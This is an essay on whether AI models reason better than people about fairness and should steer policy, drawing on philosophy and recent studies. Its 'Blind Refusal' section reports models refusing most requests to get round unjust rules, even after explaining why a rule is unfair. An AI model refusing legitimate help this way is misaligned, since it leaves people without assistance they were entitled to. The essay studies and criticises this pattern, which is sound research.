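# Could AI reason better than people about fairness, and should its conclusions steer policy?

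## What would it mean for an AI to reason better about fairness?

Distributive justice is the question of how a society should share benefits and burdens among its members. Governments answer it whenever they set a tax schedule, order a waiting list for public housing, or write a rule for ranking kidney patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* argues that a government also takes a side when it leaves a policy alone because people disagree about it, since it treats the existing distribution as better than any available alternative.

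Software already shapes many of these answers. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, lists welfare eligibility, public housing, bail, mortgages and insurance among the decisions that algorithms now influence. Such tools mostly give a score or a ruling. A language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, can also give an argument. If an official asks it how to divide a budget, it will propose a division and explain why. A machine might therefore reason about fair shares better than the officials, judges and voters who settle them now, and governments might then have grounds to act on its conclusions. Assessing either possibility requires a definition of "better".

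### The main principles

The simplest principle is strict equality, under which everyone gets the same level of goods. Its best-known difficulty is that some inequality can leave everybody better off, for instance if higher pay for productive work increases the total. John Rawls addressed this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which set the terms of the modern debate. His "difference principle" permits inequalities only so far as they improve the position of the least advantaged. Maximin is a simpler, related rule that picks the option in which the worst-off person does best. Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, such as its tax and property law, so using maximin to divide a handful of objects adapts his idea.

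The utilitarian rule is to choose the option with the largest total welfare, however unevenly it is distributed. Rawls objected that this treats a society like a single person. A person may sensibly accept suffering now for a better life later, but when one person loses so that another can gain, nobody experiences both the loss and the gain.

Desert theorists consider what people did. They disagree about whether people earn a reward for the value of their contribution, the effort behind it, or the burdens the work placed on them. A principle of need is based instead on what people lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of Aristotle's view that when there are too few flutes to go round, the best players should have them. Someone who cares mainly about need would want to know who lacks what.

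Two further ideas come from the mathematics of fair division. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. It is equitable if everyone values their own share equally, or as nearly equally as possible. We can test for envy by asking each person to compare their share with others, but testing for equitability requires comparing how satisfied different people are. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick reject all standards that judge a distribution by its pattern. They hold that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly, which can't be determined from the outcome alone.

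### A bicycle, a desk and a laptop

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, constructed a problem in which several of these rules give different answers, as part of a comparison between language models and people. The problem has two people and three indivisible goods. Hosseini and Khanna don't name them, so we'll call the people Ruth and Omar, and the goods a bicycle, a desk and a laptop. Ruth values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, in that order, and Omar values them at 35, 40 and 25. A bundle is worth the sum of its parts, and a good may go to nobody.

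| Rule | Ruth gets | Omar gets | Nobody gets | Value to Ruth, to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | bicycle | desk | laptop | 45, 40 |
| Equitable | laptop | bicycle | desk | 35, 35 |
| Maximin | bicycle | desk, laptop | – | 45, 65 |
| Utilitarian | bicycle, laptop | desk | – | 80, 40 |

Three of the four rows give Ruth the bicycle and Omar the desk, and differ only over the laptop. If Ruth gets it, the total is 120, the highest possible, but Omar has only 40. If Omar gets it, the total drops to 110, and the worse-off person, now Ruth, has 45. The utilitarian rule and maximin therefore differ on whether raising the welfare of whoever has least by five points justifies losing ten points of total welfare.

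Of the three choices, only throwing the laptop away leaves no envy, though it looks perverse. If Omar gets the laptop, Ruth values her own share at 45 and his at 55. If Ruth gets it, Omar values his share at 40 and hers at 60. No other way of giving out all three goods avoids envy either. Each person values the three goods together at 100, so to be free of envy each must hold a share worth at least 50 to them. No single good is worth 50 to either person, so each would need two goods, and there are only three.

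The equitable division is the strangest of the four because it discards the desk, Omar's favourite, and leaves both people with less than the envy-free division in the first row would. The table omits desert and need because they can't be judged from the valuations. Some readers would change their answer if they learned that Omar had built the desk, or that Ruth had no other way of getting to work, and the valuations don't include such facts.

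Each of the three goods can go to Ruth, to Omar or to nobody, which makes 27 possible allocations, few enough to check by hand. A computer can search far larger problems, but the AI or a person still has to choose the principle of fairness that the allocation should satisfy, because calculation doesn't supply one.

A second hidden choice is to make both people's values add up to 100, which assumes that Ruth and Omar have equally much at stake. Suppose Omar gets twice as much out of everything, so that his values are 70, 80 and 50. The utilitarian rule now gives him all three goods, because he values each one more than Ruth does. The maximin rule now gives the laptop to Ruth instead of Omar, and each of them ends up with 80. Only the envy-free answers stay the same, because they don't depend on comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. A machine that recommends a utilitarian or maximin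 division relies on such comparisons, which some philosophers doubt anyone can make, even in theory.

### Conditions that nobody can meet together

One natural response is to let people vote on what to do with the laptop. Suppose one voter would most like to discard it, then to give it to Omar, then to give it to Ruth. A second voter ranks the options Omar, Ruth, discard, and a third ranks them Ruth, discard, Omar. The majority's preferences then form a cycle, because two of the three voters prefer discarding the laptop to giving it to Omar, two prefer Omar to Ruth, and two prefer Ruth to discarding it.

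The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this trouble extends well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, with more than two options, no procedure for combining individual rankings into a collective one can do all of the following: accept whatever rankings people happen to have, always produce a ranking without circles, respect a unanimous preference, prevent any one person from always getting their way, and settle each pair of options by looking only at how people rank that pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen concluded that social decisions need more information than rankings provide. A system that could measure how much each outcome matters to each person might supply that information, but it would then need to make the comparison between Ruth and Omar that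 changed the answer above.

Suppose a benefits office scores each claim for the chance that it contains an error. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) examined three proposed conditions for treating two groups fairly. Scores should match actual error rates within each group, so that about three in ten claims scored 0.3 contain an error. Claimants who made errors should have the same average score in both groups, and so should claimants who made none. They proved that no scoring method can satisfy all three conditions unless the groups have identical error rates or the method predicts perfectly.

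As a simplified example, suppose an office knows only that half the claims from one district contain errors, compared with a fifth of those from another. The accurate scores are then 0.5 and 0.2, so claimants with no errors in the first district score two and a half times as high as those in the second. The theorem holds whether a person or a program does the scoring. Near-perfect prediction would allow all three conditions to be nearly met, so a better machine would help here. Until prediction is that accurate, someone has to decide which condition to relax.

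### What a cut will do, and whose loss matters more

Suppose a city has to cut its spending on rent support by a tenth. It could cut payments by a tenth for all ten thousand households that receive them, or it could protect the poorest and end payments to the two thousand households nearest the income limit. Part of this choice is factual. The city needs to know how many households will fall behind on the rent, move away or lose their homes under each plan, and how much it will then spend on shelters. Evidence can help answer these questions, and an AI system that forecasts better than the city's analysts will answer them better.

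The other part is about value, such as whether a small loss to ten thousand households is worse than a large loss to two thousand, and whether it matters that some of the two thousand signed leases believing the payments would continue. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is" without another "ought". Expert advice tends to obscure the difference between facts and values, and listeners usually notice only the science. When an economist says that the central bank should raise interest rates, the advice rests on forecasts of inflation and unemployment, and also, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, on a view about how much each of them matters.

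How much the city could gain from better forecasts depends on how much disagreement about fairness is really disagreement about facts. Philosophers who think moral claims can be true are split on this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005). Some hold that people mostly share basic principles and disagree about what will happen. Others think some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If the first group is right, a superb forecaster would settle most of the argument over rent support. Otherwise, a smaller argument would remain, though people could no longer present their preferences as predictions.

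The factual part also depends partly on values, because someone has to decide what to count. A forecast that covers evictions but not overcrowding may bias the council towards one plan even if every figure is accurate.

### Three meanings of "better"

An AI might apply a given principle more accurately and consistently than people do. Applying principles this way is part of justice. Roman law defined justice as a "constant and perpetual will" to give each person their due, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the phrase to applying rules impartially. Two families in the same circumstances, for example, should get the same answer whichever clerk handles their case. This kind of improvement is also the easiest to check, since one can compare the AI's output with the rule.

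AI may have the most room to improve on human reasoning when applying the utilitarian rule. Utilitarians who accept the same principle recommend everything from heavy state intervention to laissez-faire, because each has to guess how a policy will affect the welfare of millions of different people. A system that could estimate those effects would narrow the range of recommendations. But a machine can apply a bad rule perfectly, and even a simple rule has to be specified before anyone can apply it. For example, "equal shares" might mean equal income or equal wealth, measured this year or over a lifetime.

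More ambitiously, reasoning better could mean reaching the conclusions people would reach after full reflection. Rawls gave the standard account of such reflection, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts from considered judgments, the ones she makes when well informed, calm and without anything to gain. She looks for principles that fit and explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other until they agree. Someone who began by favouring the equitable division of the three goods might give it up after noticing that another division leaves both people better off. The method also allows her to keep it and accept the waste, if equality matters that much to her.

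In its full form, the process requires considering every principle that might plausibly fit and every relevant argument for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls "impossibly demanding". A machine seems to have an advantage here, since it can work through far more arguments than a person has time for. But the method doesn't guarantee that people who start from different convictions will reach the same conclusions, so there may be many endpoints to match. An argument also changes the equilibrium only if it persuades the person who is reflecting. Even a good forecast of where Ruth would end up is not yet her own judgment, and nobody can check it against her finished reflection because nobody completes the process.

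In the most ambitious sense, an AI that reasons better about fairness gets closer to the moral truth. What this means depends on whether there is a moral truth. Moral realists hold that moral claims are about facts and that some of them are true. On their view, "the city should protect the poorest households" could be true even if most voters reject it, so an AI could be right about it when most voters are wrong. Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Some think they are natural facts that science can study, such as facts about what satisfies the desires people want to have, while others think they lie outside science.

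On the strongest versions of moral realism, facts about fairness do not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that facts independent of human minds are the ones everybody could be mistaken about. An AI that reasoned better could therefore correct more of people's mistakes, but its conclusions would be harder to verify. If it reached a surprising conclusion about fairness, universal human agreement or disagreement would not settle whether it was right. People would have to judge the conclusion by its arguments, using the same moral judgments whose reliability is in doubt.

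Some anti-realists can still say that an AI has come nearer the truth about fairness. Error theorists cannot, because they think moral claims are meant to state facts but are never true, as atheists think of claims about God. On their view, an AI can only improve the factual accuracy and consistency of moral reasoning. Noncognitivists think moral judgments express attitudes and are not meant to state facts. They can say "it is true that cruelty is wrong" if calling a claim true just reasserts it. So a noncognitivist who says that an AI has come nearer the truth about rent support is endorsing the attitudes in its answer, not measuring the answer against an independent fact.

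Non-objectivists hold that moral facts exist but depend on people, as prices do. A diamond is worth a thousand dollars only because of what people will pay, yet an amateur can misjudge its price where an appraiser would get it right. Similarly, an AI could be better than people at judging what is fair. Constructivists hold, more specifically, that moral truths are whatever follows from a suitable standpoint, such as that of an impartial spectator or a fully rational agent, which makes explicit the commitments people already have. For them, getting closer to the truth is nearly the same as matching what people would conclude on full reflection. Some philosophers count this as a kind of realism, while stricter realists reply that it no longer describes what they mean by moral truth.

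Evidence that an AI reasons better about fairness may thus show only that it applies a formula accurately. Ten thousand correctly calculated payments, for example, are good evidence of accuracy but no evidence that the formula was fair.

### From informing to deciding

An AI that reasons better in one of these senses can have much or little influence on what a government does. "Steering" here means any influence of an AI's output on policy, and it comes in four degrees. An AI could influence the city's rent support to any of these degrees.

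At the lowest degree, the system informs. The council asks what each plan will do, receives estimates of arrears, evictions and costs, and then argues and votes as it always has. At the next degree, the system also advises, for example by recommending that the council protect the poorest households and giving its reasons. A councillor who reads the reasons and finds them sound has changed her mind in the ordinary way. Her colleague, who votes for the plan because the system has a good record, is practising deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of who or what reached it, without judging the reasons.

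The system sets the default when it works out a new payment for every household and the letters go out unless an official steps in. Officials keep all their formal power, but agreeing now takes no effort, while disagreeing takes time and probably a written explanation. At the highest degree, the system decides, and payments change without anyone's approval. Software at either of these upper degrees is an automated decision system, one that makes or largely settles an official decision about a person, and it need not involve machine learning. Reaching a good answer also doesn't by itself confer legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, and Gabriel holds that institutions owe the public a justification for using AI in such roles.

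How much the machine decides is separate from who chose the principle. The council could debate the values in public, vote to protect the poorest, and have the machine calculate each payment. The machine would then decide ten thousand cases under a principle that elected people chose. Or the council could make every decision itself, but adopt the machine's recommendation without any councillor examining the principle behind it. The machine would only be advising in the second case, but it would have more influence over who bears the cut.

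## Are AI models already good at moral reasoning, and how could anyone tell?

In July 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best AI models probably reason about morality better than the median person. He argues from everyday experience that a leading model asked about a personal dilemma or a question of public policy will almost always give a more sensible answer than most people would. He also cites his research group's experiments. Until about 2022, Lazar had mostly thought that trying to build ethics into machines was a waste of time.

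Lazar's claim concerns normative competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He divides it into two parts. Analytical competence is knowing which reasons bear on a choice and which action they support. Behavioural competence is being disposed to take that action. A person can have either without the other. For example, a clerk may know why a claimant deserves an exception and still turn her away, or may do the right thing without being able to explain it. Most of the group's experiments test analytical competence, and Lazar is most confident about that part.

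### Marking answers without an answer key

Following Rawls, Lazar assumes that people in a liberal democracy will go on disagreeing about deep moral questions. His group therefore grades a model's answers on whether they are reasonable, not whether they are right. An answer is reasonable if it falls within the range a society accepts and has good reasoning behind it. If a city has to cut rent support, "spread the cut evenly" and "protect the poorest" could both pass, but "cut off whoever complained last year" could not. Two models could reach opposite conclusions and both score well, so a high score doesn't show that a model is close to the moral truth.

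In *Discerning What Matters*, an early study, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models twelve moral dilemmas from earlier research and recruited members of the public to answer the same ones. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of five criteria, including identifying the morally important facts and weighing them. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any criterion, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers to each dilemma, which gave the human side some advantage.

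Published dilemmas are easier to answer because their writers have already removed the irrelevant details. For a second experiment, the researchers used twelve unpublished cases that buried the important facts among unimportant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at spotting what mattered. Those models are old, and Lazar reports that current ones do much better. In a newer test with 1,000 cases, current models picked out largely the same facts whether or not the researchers had added distracting details. This is good evidence that such details no longer mislead them, though a model that overlooked the same fact both times would also pass.

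The group's most favourable result came from re-examining models' low scores on MoReBench, a test of 1,000 moral dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. Each dilemma has a checklist, written by philosophers, of what a good analysis should contain. Leading models' analyses earned only about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) objected that nobody knew what a philosopher's analysis would have scored, because the philosophers had written only the checklists. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models captured 83.6 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' checklists.

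Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. However, one AI model identified and rewrote the faulty criteria and another reviewed the changes, so AI systems played a large part in setting the standard that AI systems then met. The checklist result has a different weakness. One of the smallest models in the study captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, nearly as much as the top models. Either this sort of moral knowledge is easy to acquire, or the test can't distinguish an excellent reasoner from an adequate one.

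The philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the points on the models' checklists as the models missed of the philosophers' points. Most of the difference came from points about method, such as separating facts from assumptions. The two sides were about level on consequences, harms and benefits, which are central to most decisions about public money.

### Seeing that a rule is unjust and enforcing it anyway

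The models look weaker on behaviour. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models can tell rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. The researchers built 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair. In the others, the rule came from someone with no authority to impose it, was unjust or absurd, or was sound but unfairly applied, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship, and others involved landlords, employers, schools and automated systems. The researchers kept only cases in which a political moderate would see the problem immediately.

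Across 18 configurations, the models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests that involved a bad rule. Some of these refusals may have been justified for a separate reason, because more than half of the requests called for information that could itself be dangerous. The models still refused 59.6 per cent of the remaining requests.

The model discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5 per cent of the bad-rule cases and in more than half of its refusals. Human reviewers thought the AI system classifying the answers counted too many of them as including this discussion, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, in many answers the model examined what might be wrong with a rule and then declined to help, which is the gap between analytical and behavioural competence that Lazar describes.

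Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with at most 10.8 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive but no better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Claude and Gemini were the best at telling them apart, though neither did it well. Lazar blames the training that teaches models to follow their own rules, which he thinks also leads them to defend everyone else's.

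Some of the refusals are defensible. A chatbot gets only one side of a story and can't check it, whereas the study treats the user's account as true. But the same habit would be harmful in a benefits office, where the file contains the evidence. A model handling appeals there might apply a rule to a claimant even after explaining fluently why it is unfair to her.

### What high ratings measure

Danica Dillion and colleagues published the best-known comparison between a model and a professional ethicist in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an early version. In the first study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by other people and by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, and found the model's slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the second, 900 people rated advice on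 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

A team that included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School made a similar comparison using GPT-4 and found no significant difference between the model's advice and Appiah's. The judges included ethical experts, students and people recruited online, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*.

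Both studies measured how good the advice seemed to its readers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about for a long time, and that the average of many casual judgments isn't more reliable than Appiah's judgment. Style also affects ratings, and GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which might explain part of its lead. Terwiesch himself points out that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that its advice is good.

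Eyal Aharoni and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). Their participants rated GPT-4's moral passages above those of university students, but the researchers still doubted that the model had moral intelligence. They noted that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, as GPT-4 could. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style.

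The second experiment by Kilov and colleagues gives the strongest reason to distrust ratings. It also included answers from professional philosophers, and the raters didn't prefer these to the public's answers on any of the five counts. Perhaps training in moral philosophy makes no difference to such answers. If it does, ordinary raters couldn't see the difference, and they would be no better at recognising an expert machine.

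Attractive advice can also contain systematic errors. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured inaction over action even more than people do. Unlike people, they were also biased in answering yes-or-no questions, so the wording of a question could change the recommendation. Julia Haas and colleagues call the general difficulty the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

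### Conclusions that nobody can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. Some parts of a moral argument can be checked the same way, including whether the premises contradict each other and whether the conclusion follows. But no experiment or calculation confirms a premise such as "a large loss to two thousand households is worse than a small loss to ten thousand", and neither does agreement with popular opinion. Kilov and colleagues compare matching popular opinion to perfectly predicting how people answer maths questions, which would reproduce their mistakes along with their correct answers.

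In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of "maybe 60%" that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs fall short, the blogger argues, they will probably get closer than people do. The post is part of a wider case for handing important decisions to AI. The 60 per cent is a personal judgment not based on any calculation, and the blogger doesn't say when such AIs might be built.

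The main argument is an analogy with people, who know many things they can't verify, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and their ability to do philosophy was a by-product of general intelligence. AI developers could aim for philosophical ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress might be quick, and advanced AIs could do a lot of work on inventing better methods.

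Bentham's Bulldog describes two methods in some detail. In the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Once this produces AIs that are better at philosophy than the philosophers, those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The method relies on the fact that people can often recognise better work than they can produce. In the second method, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several AIs to form beliefs in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which does best at mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, and then ask that one the moral questions.

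The post admits that either plan could fail. A perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, in which case climbing the ladder would improve their arguments without settling the disagreement. Careful reflection might also make an AI's beliefs more coherent without correcting its mistaken starting points.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, worries that AI might speed up technology far more than philosophy. Developers can train a system quickly on tasks such as programming, where a test shows whether the answer works. Philosophy has no such test, and people don't agree on what makes philosophical reasoning good. Dai thinks working this out could take decades. If technology races ahead in the meantime, societies would face a rush of new moral questions with little more wisdom than they have now.

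Dai's worry is compatible with odds of 60 per cent, since those odds concern what is possible in principle and Dai is asking what will happen in time. The experiments by Lazar's group count somewhat against the worry, because models became much better at moral reasoning without anyone having an answer key. But a system trained on human writing could reach a thoughtful person's level by imitation. Going beyond that level is harder, and it is where people would most need a way to check the result.

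### Four ways to check

*Consistency.* A reasoner that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests models for such contradictions. If a model prefers a clinic offering basic care to a repaired bridge, it should also prefer a clinic offering excellent care to the same bridge. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, graded from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

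On average the models passed 59.5 per cent of these comparisons, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with time to reason before answering, passed 80.1 per cent. When comparing two grades directly, the models picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time. Time to reason raised the smallest version of GPT-5.4 from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but larger models weren't reliably more coherent. The test is strict, because a single small dip fails the whole comparison, and no people took it, so it can't show that models are less coherent than humans. A poor result is still a reason to distrust a model, but a good result proves less, because a utilitarian machine and a maximin machine could both be perfectly consistent while one gives the laptop to Ruth and the other to Omar.

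*Agreement among models.* Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if separately built AIs converge on an answer, that is evidence that they are tracking the truth. At present they don't always converge. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models, 1,000 times each, whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, sacrificing one person to save several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and o1-mini 99.2 per cent. When saving the group meant pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1 per cent of the time.

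Agreement among models would also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three models are each right 80 per cent of the time. All three will be wrong together in fewer than one case in a hundred if their errors are independent, but in one case in five if they make the same errors. Shared errors are likely because models learn from much the same human writing. The bias towards inaction that PsyPost describes, for example, appeared across different models. A panel of those models could agree that a city should leave its rent policy alone just because they all share that bias.

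*Expert panels.* Philosophers can point out a consideration that a model has missed or a step that doesn't follow. They are less able to certify its conclusion, because they disagree among themselves. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases. It needed a definite verdict for every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at most approximate the one who trained it. A larger panel can record the disagreement but can't remove it. The escalating ladder would start with such a panel, and the choice of its members might influence every later generation.

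*Track record on facts.* A city could ask a system in January how many households will lose their homes under a plan, and count them in December. This is the most dependable check, but it tests forecasts only for the plan that the city adopts, and it doesn't test judgments about whose loss matters more. Shulman's proposal assumes that good habits of reasoning carry over from forecasts to moral judgments. But Ajayi and colleagues found that models given time to reason passed 89 per cent of the coherence comparisons about life and species and only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. If coherence varies that much between moral topics, success at forecasting is weak evidence of good moral judgment.

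### Can a machine give moral advice at all?

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises an objection that would apply even to a machine that passed every check. He imagines that Adam must decide whether to continue treatment for his father, who is in a coma. Treatment would probably give his father another decade of life, in poorer health. If his father dies, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, although nobody would object if Adam had used an app to calculate compound interest or followed a mechanic's advice about his car.

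Sparrow argues that anyone competent can solve a mathematics or engineering problem on someone else's behalf, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Adam can't pass on the responsibility, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision. Moral advice also gets part of its weight from the person giving it. A sentence that would be banal on a tea towel can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived through a similar choice. Machines have no such lives and can't stand behind their words, so Sparrow concludes that they can advise only in the way a book can.

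One reply is to change the story so that Adam reads the app's reasons, argues with them, asks what they imply for his father and then makes up his own mind. Most of the shallowness disappears, which suggests that the problem was Adam's deference, not the source of the advice. Sparrow can accept some of this, since he agrees that anyone may usefully explain a moral theory or supply a fact. But a language model, unlike a book, can answer Adam's questions. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, which discusses a couple who ask an app whether to have a child, takes Sparrow's argument seriously but rejects his conclusion.

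Sparrow also argues that machines can't act ethically themselves, at least for the foreseeable future, because nobody could make sense of the idea of a machine feeling remorse for what it had done. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Bentham's Bulldog considers a related worry, that an AI which can't feel pain might not see why pain is bad. The post replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions about this, and that people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking if consciousness turns out to be necessary. The first reply is about whether a machine's judgments are accurate, so it doesn't answer Sparrow's point about remorse.

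His argument fits Adam's decision better than a council's. A councillor deciding about ten thousand households acts on behalf of other people and owes them reasons they can assess for themselves, regardless of who first thought of those reasons. Even then, what a tenant who has lost her home tells the council about eviction can carry more weight than the same statement from a machine. If the council adopts a machine's plan and families become homeless, the councillors must answer for it.

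## How do AI models divide scarce things, compared with people?

The ratings and checklists described so far measure how well a model discusses a moral problem. A housing office with fewer flats than applicants has the narrower problem of deciding who should get one. Several research groups have given models choices like this and compared their answers with people's. Most used simplified cases, but two used the records of real patients and homeless households.

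### Goods, money and equal outcomes

The first comparison is dated, since it tested models from 2024. Hosseini and Khanna used the three-good problem that introduced the principles of fairness, along with ten problems from a questionnaire that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe published in 2007. Each involves a few people, three to six goods and sometimes a little money. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 for the fairest division, 100 times per problem, and compared their answers with the original human answers.

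In one problem, three people share three goods and five units of money. The goods can be assigned so that the three people value their shares at 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the second person then brings everyone to 45. Just over 55 per cent of people proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it 8 times in 100, Gemini twice, and Claude and Llama never. The division leaves some envy, because the third person values the first person's good at 50. Giving the money to the third person instead would remove the envy, but only 12.7 per cent of people chose that.

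The pattern was similar without money. In one such problem, the most popular human answer, chosen by 32.6 per cent, was the division that gave every recipient equal value. GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. The models did return equal divisions when these were also envy-free. Hosseini and Khanna then altered two of the problems so that every other division was much more unequal, and the models still did not return the equal one.

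A further test makes it doubtful that this result shows indifference to equality. The researchers gave the models a menu of the divisions that people had proposed most often and asked them to pick the fairest. On the problem where GPT-4o had found the equal division once in 100 attempts, both GPT-4o and Claude now picked it more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever chose equality.

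One reason may be the method the models often described, which was to hand out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each one highly. This tends to produce a high total or an absence of envy, but rarely equal outcomes, which usually take a search through many combinations. Recognising an equal division on a menu only requires comparing a few numbers. GPT-4o's own divisions may therefore reflect its arithmetic more than any view of fairness. When the researchers told the models to care about inequality, even GPT-4o, the most responsive, minimised it in only about 17 per cent of its answers. Changing the order of the goods or the layout of the prompt also altered the results.

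### Judging one's own share

A model can also take the position of someone receiving a share. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) started from an experiment in which 150 people had each judged ten divisions. For each person, they gave every model the same questions in the same order, which produced about 1,500 matched pairs of answers per model.

Each participant took the role of one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one example, the participant valued the whole treasure at $236, received a trophy and a jacket worth $73 (more than a quarter of the total), and had to say whether that share was acceptable. Some participants also saw what the other pirates got, and some chose whether to keep their share or swap it.

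Models gave the same answer as the matched person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. On the yes-or-no questions, random guessing would match 50 per cent of the time. Larger and stronger models did no better. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, matched people most often, and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, matched them least often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, scored 61 per cent. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because people who saw the same question often disagreed with each other. Models agreed with people most when the share was tiny or worth more than half the treasure, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

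Most models were also stricter than people. The table gives the percentage of shares that people and three of the models accepted. A refusal to swap counts as acceptance. The first two columns cover a narrower set of divisions than the last two.

| | Saw own share only | Saw everyone's share | Asked "is it acceptable?" | Asked "keep or swap?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
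| Phi-4 | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-R1 accepted their share less often when they could see the other shares, because another share was often better. The models with the strongest reasoning almost always accepted envy-free divisions and almost never accepted weaker approximations of fairness. People's acceptance fell more gradually as divisions became less fair.

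People reacted most to the change of question, with acceptance falling from 73 to 31 per cent. Han and colleagues think this reflects more than wording, since someone can find a share acceptable and still take a better one. Three models' written reasoning shifted in a similar way. They mostly compared a share with a quarter of the total or with the other shares when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked about swapping. The way someone phrases a question on a form could therefore set an office's standard of fairness without anyone choosing it.

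In one version, participants also knew how much the others valued the shares. When a swap would benefit both sides, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80 per cent of the time. Some people accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did.

Unwillingness to sacrifice matters more for a model that negotiates on someone's behalf than for one that advises a council, since an adviser has no share of its own to give up. When goods can't be split, there may be no way to hand out everything without envy, as Ruth and Omar found. A negotiating model that insists on an envy-free division might therefore reject an offer that its user would gladly have taken.

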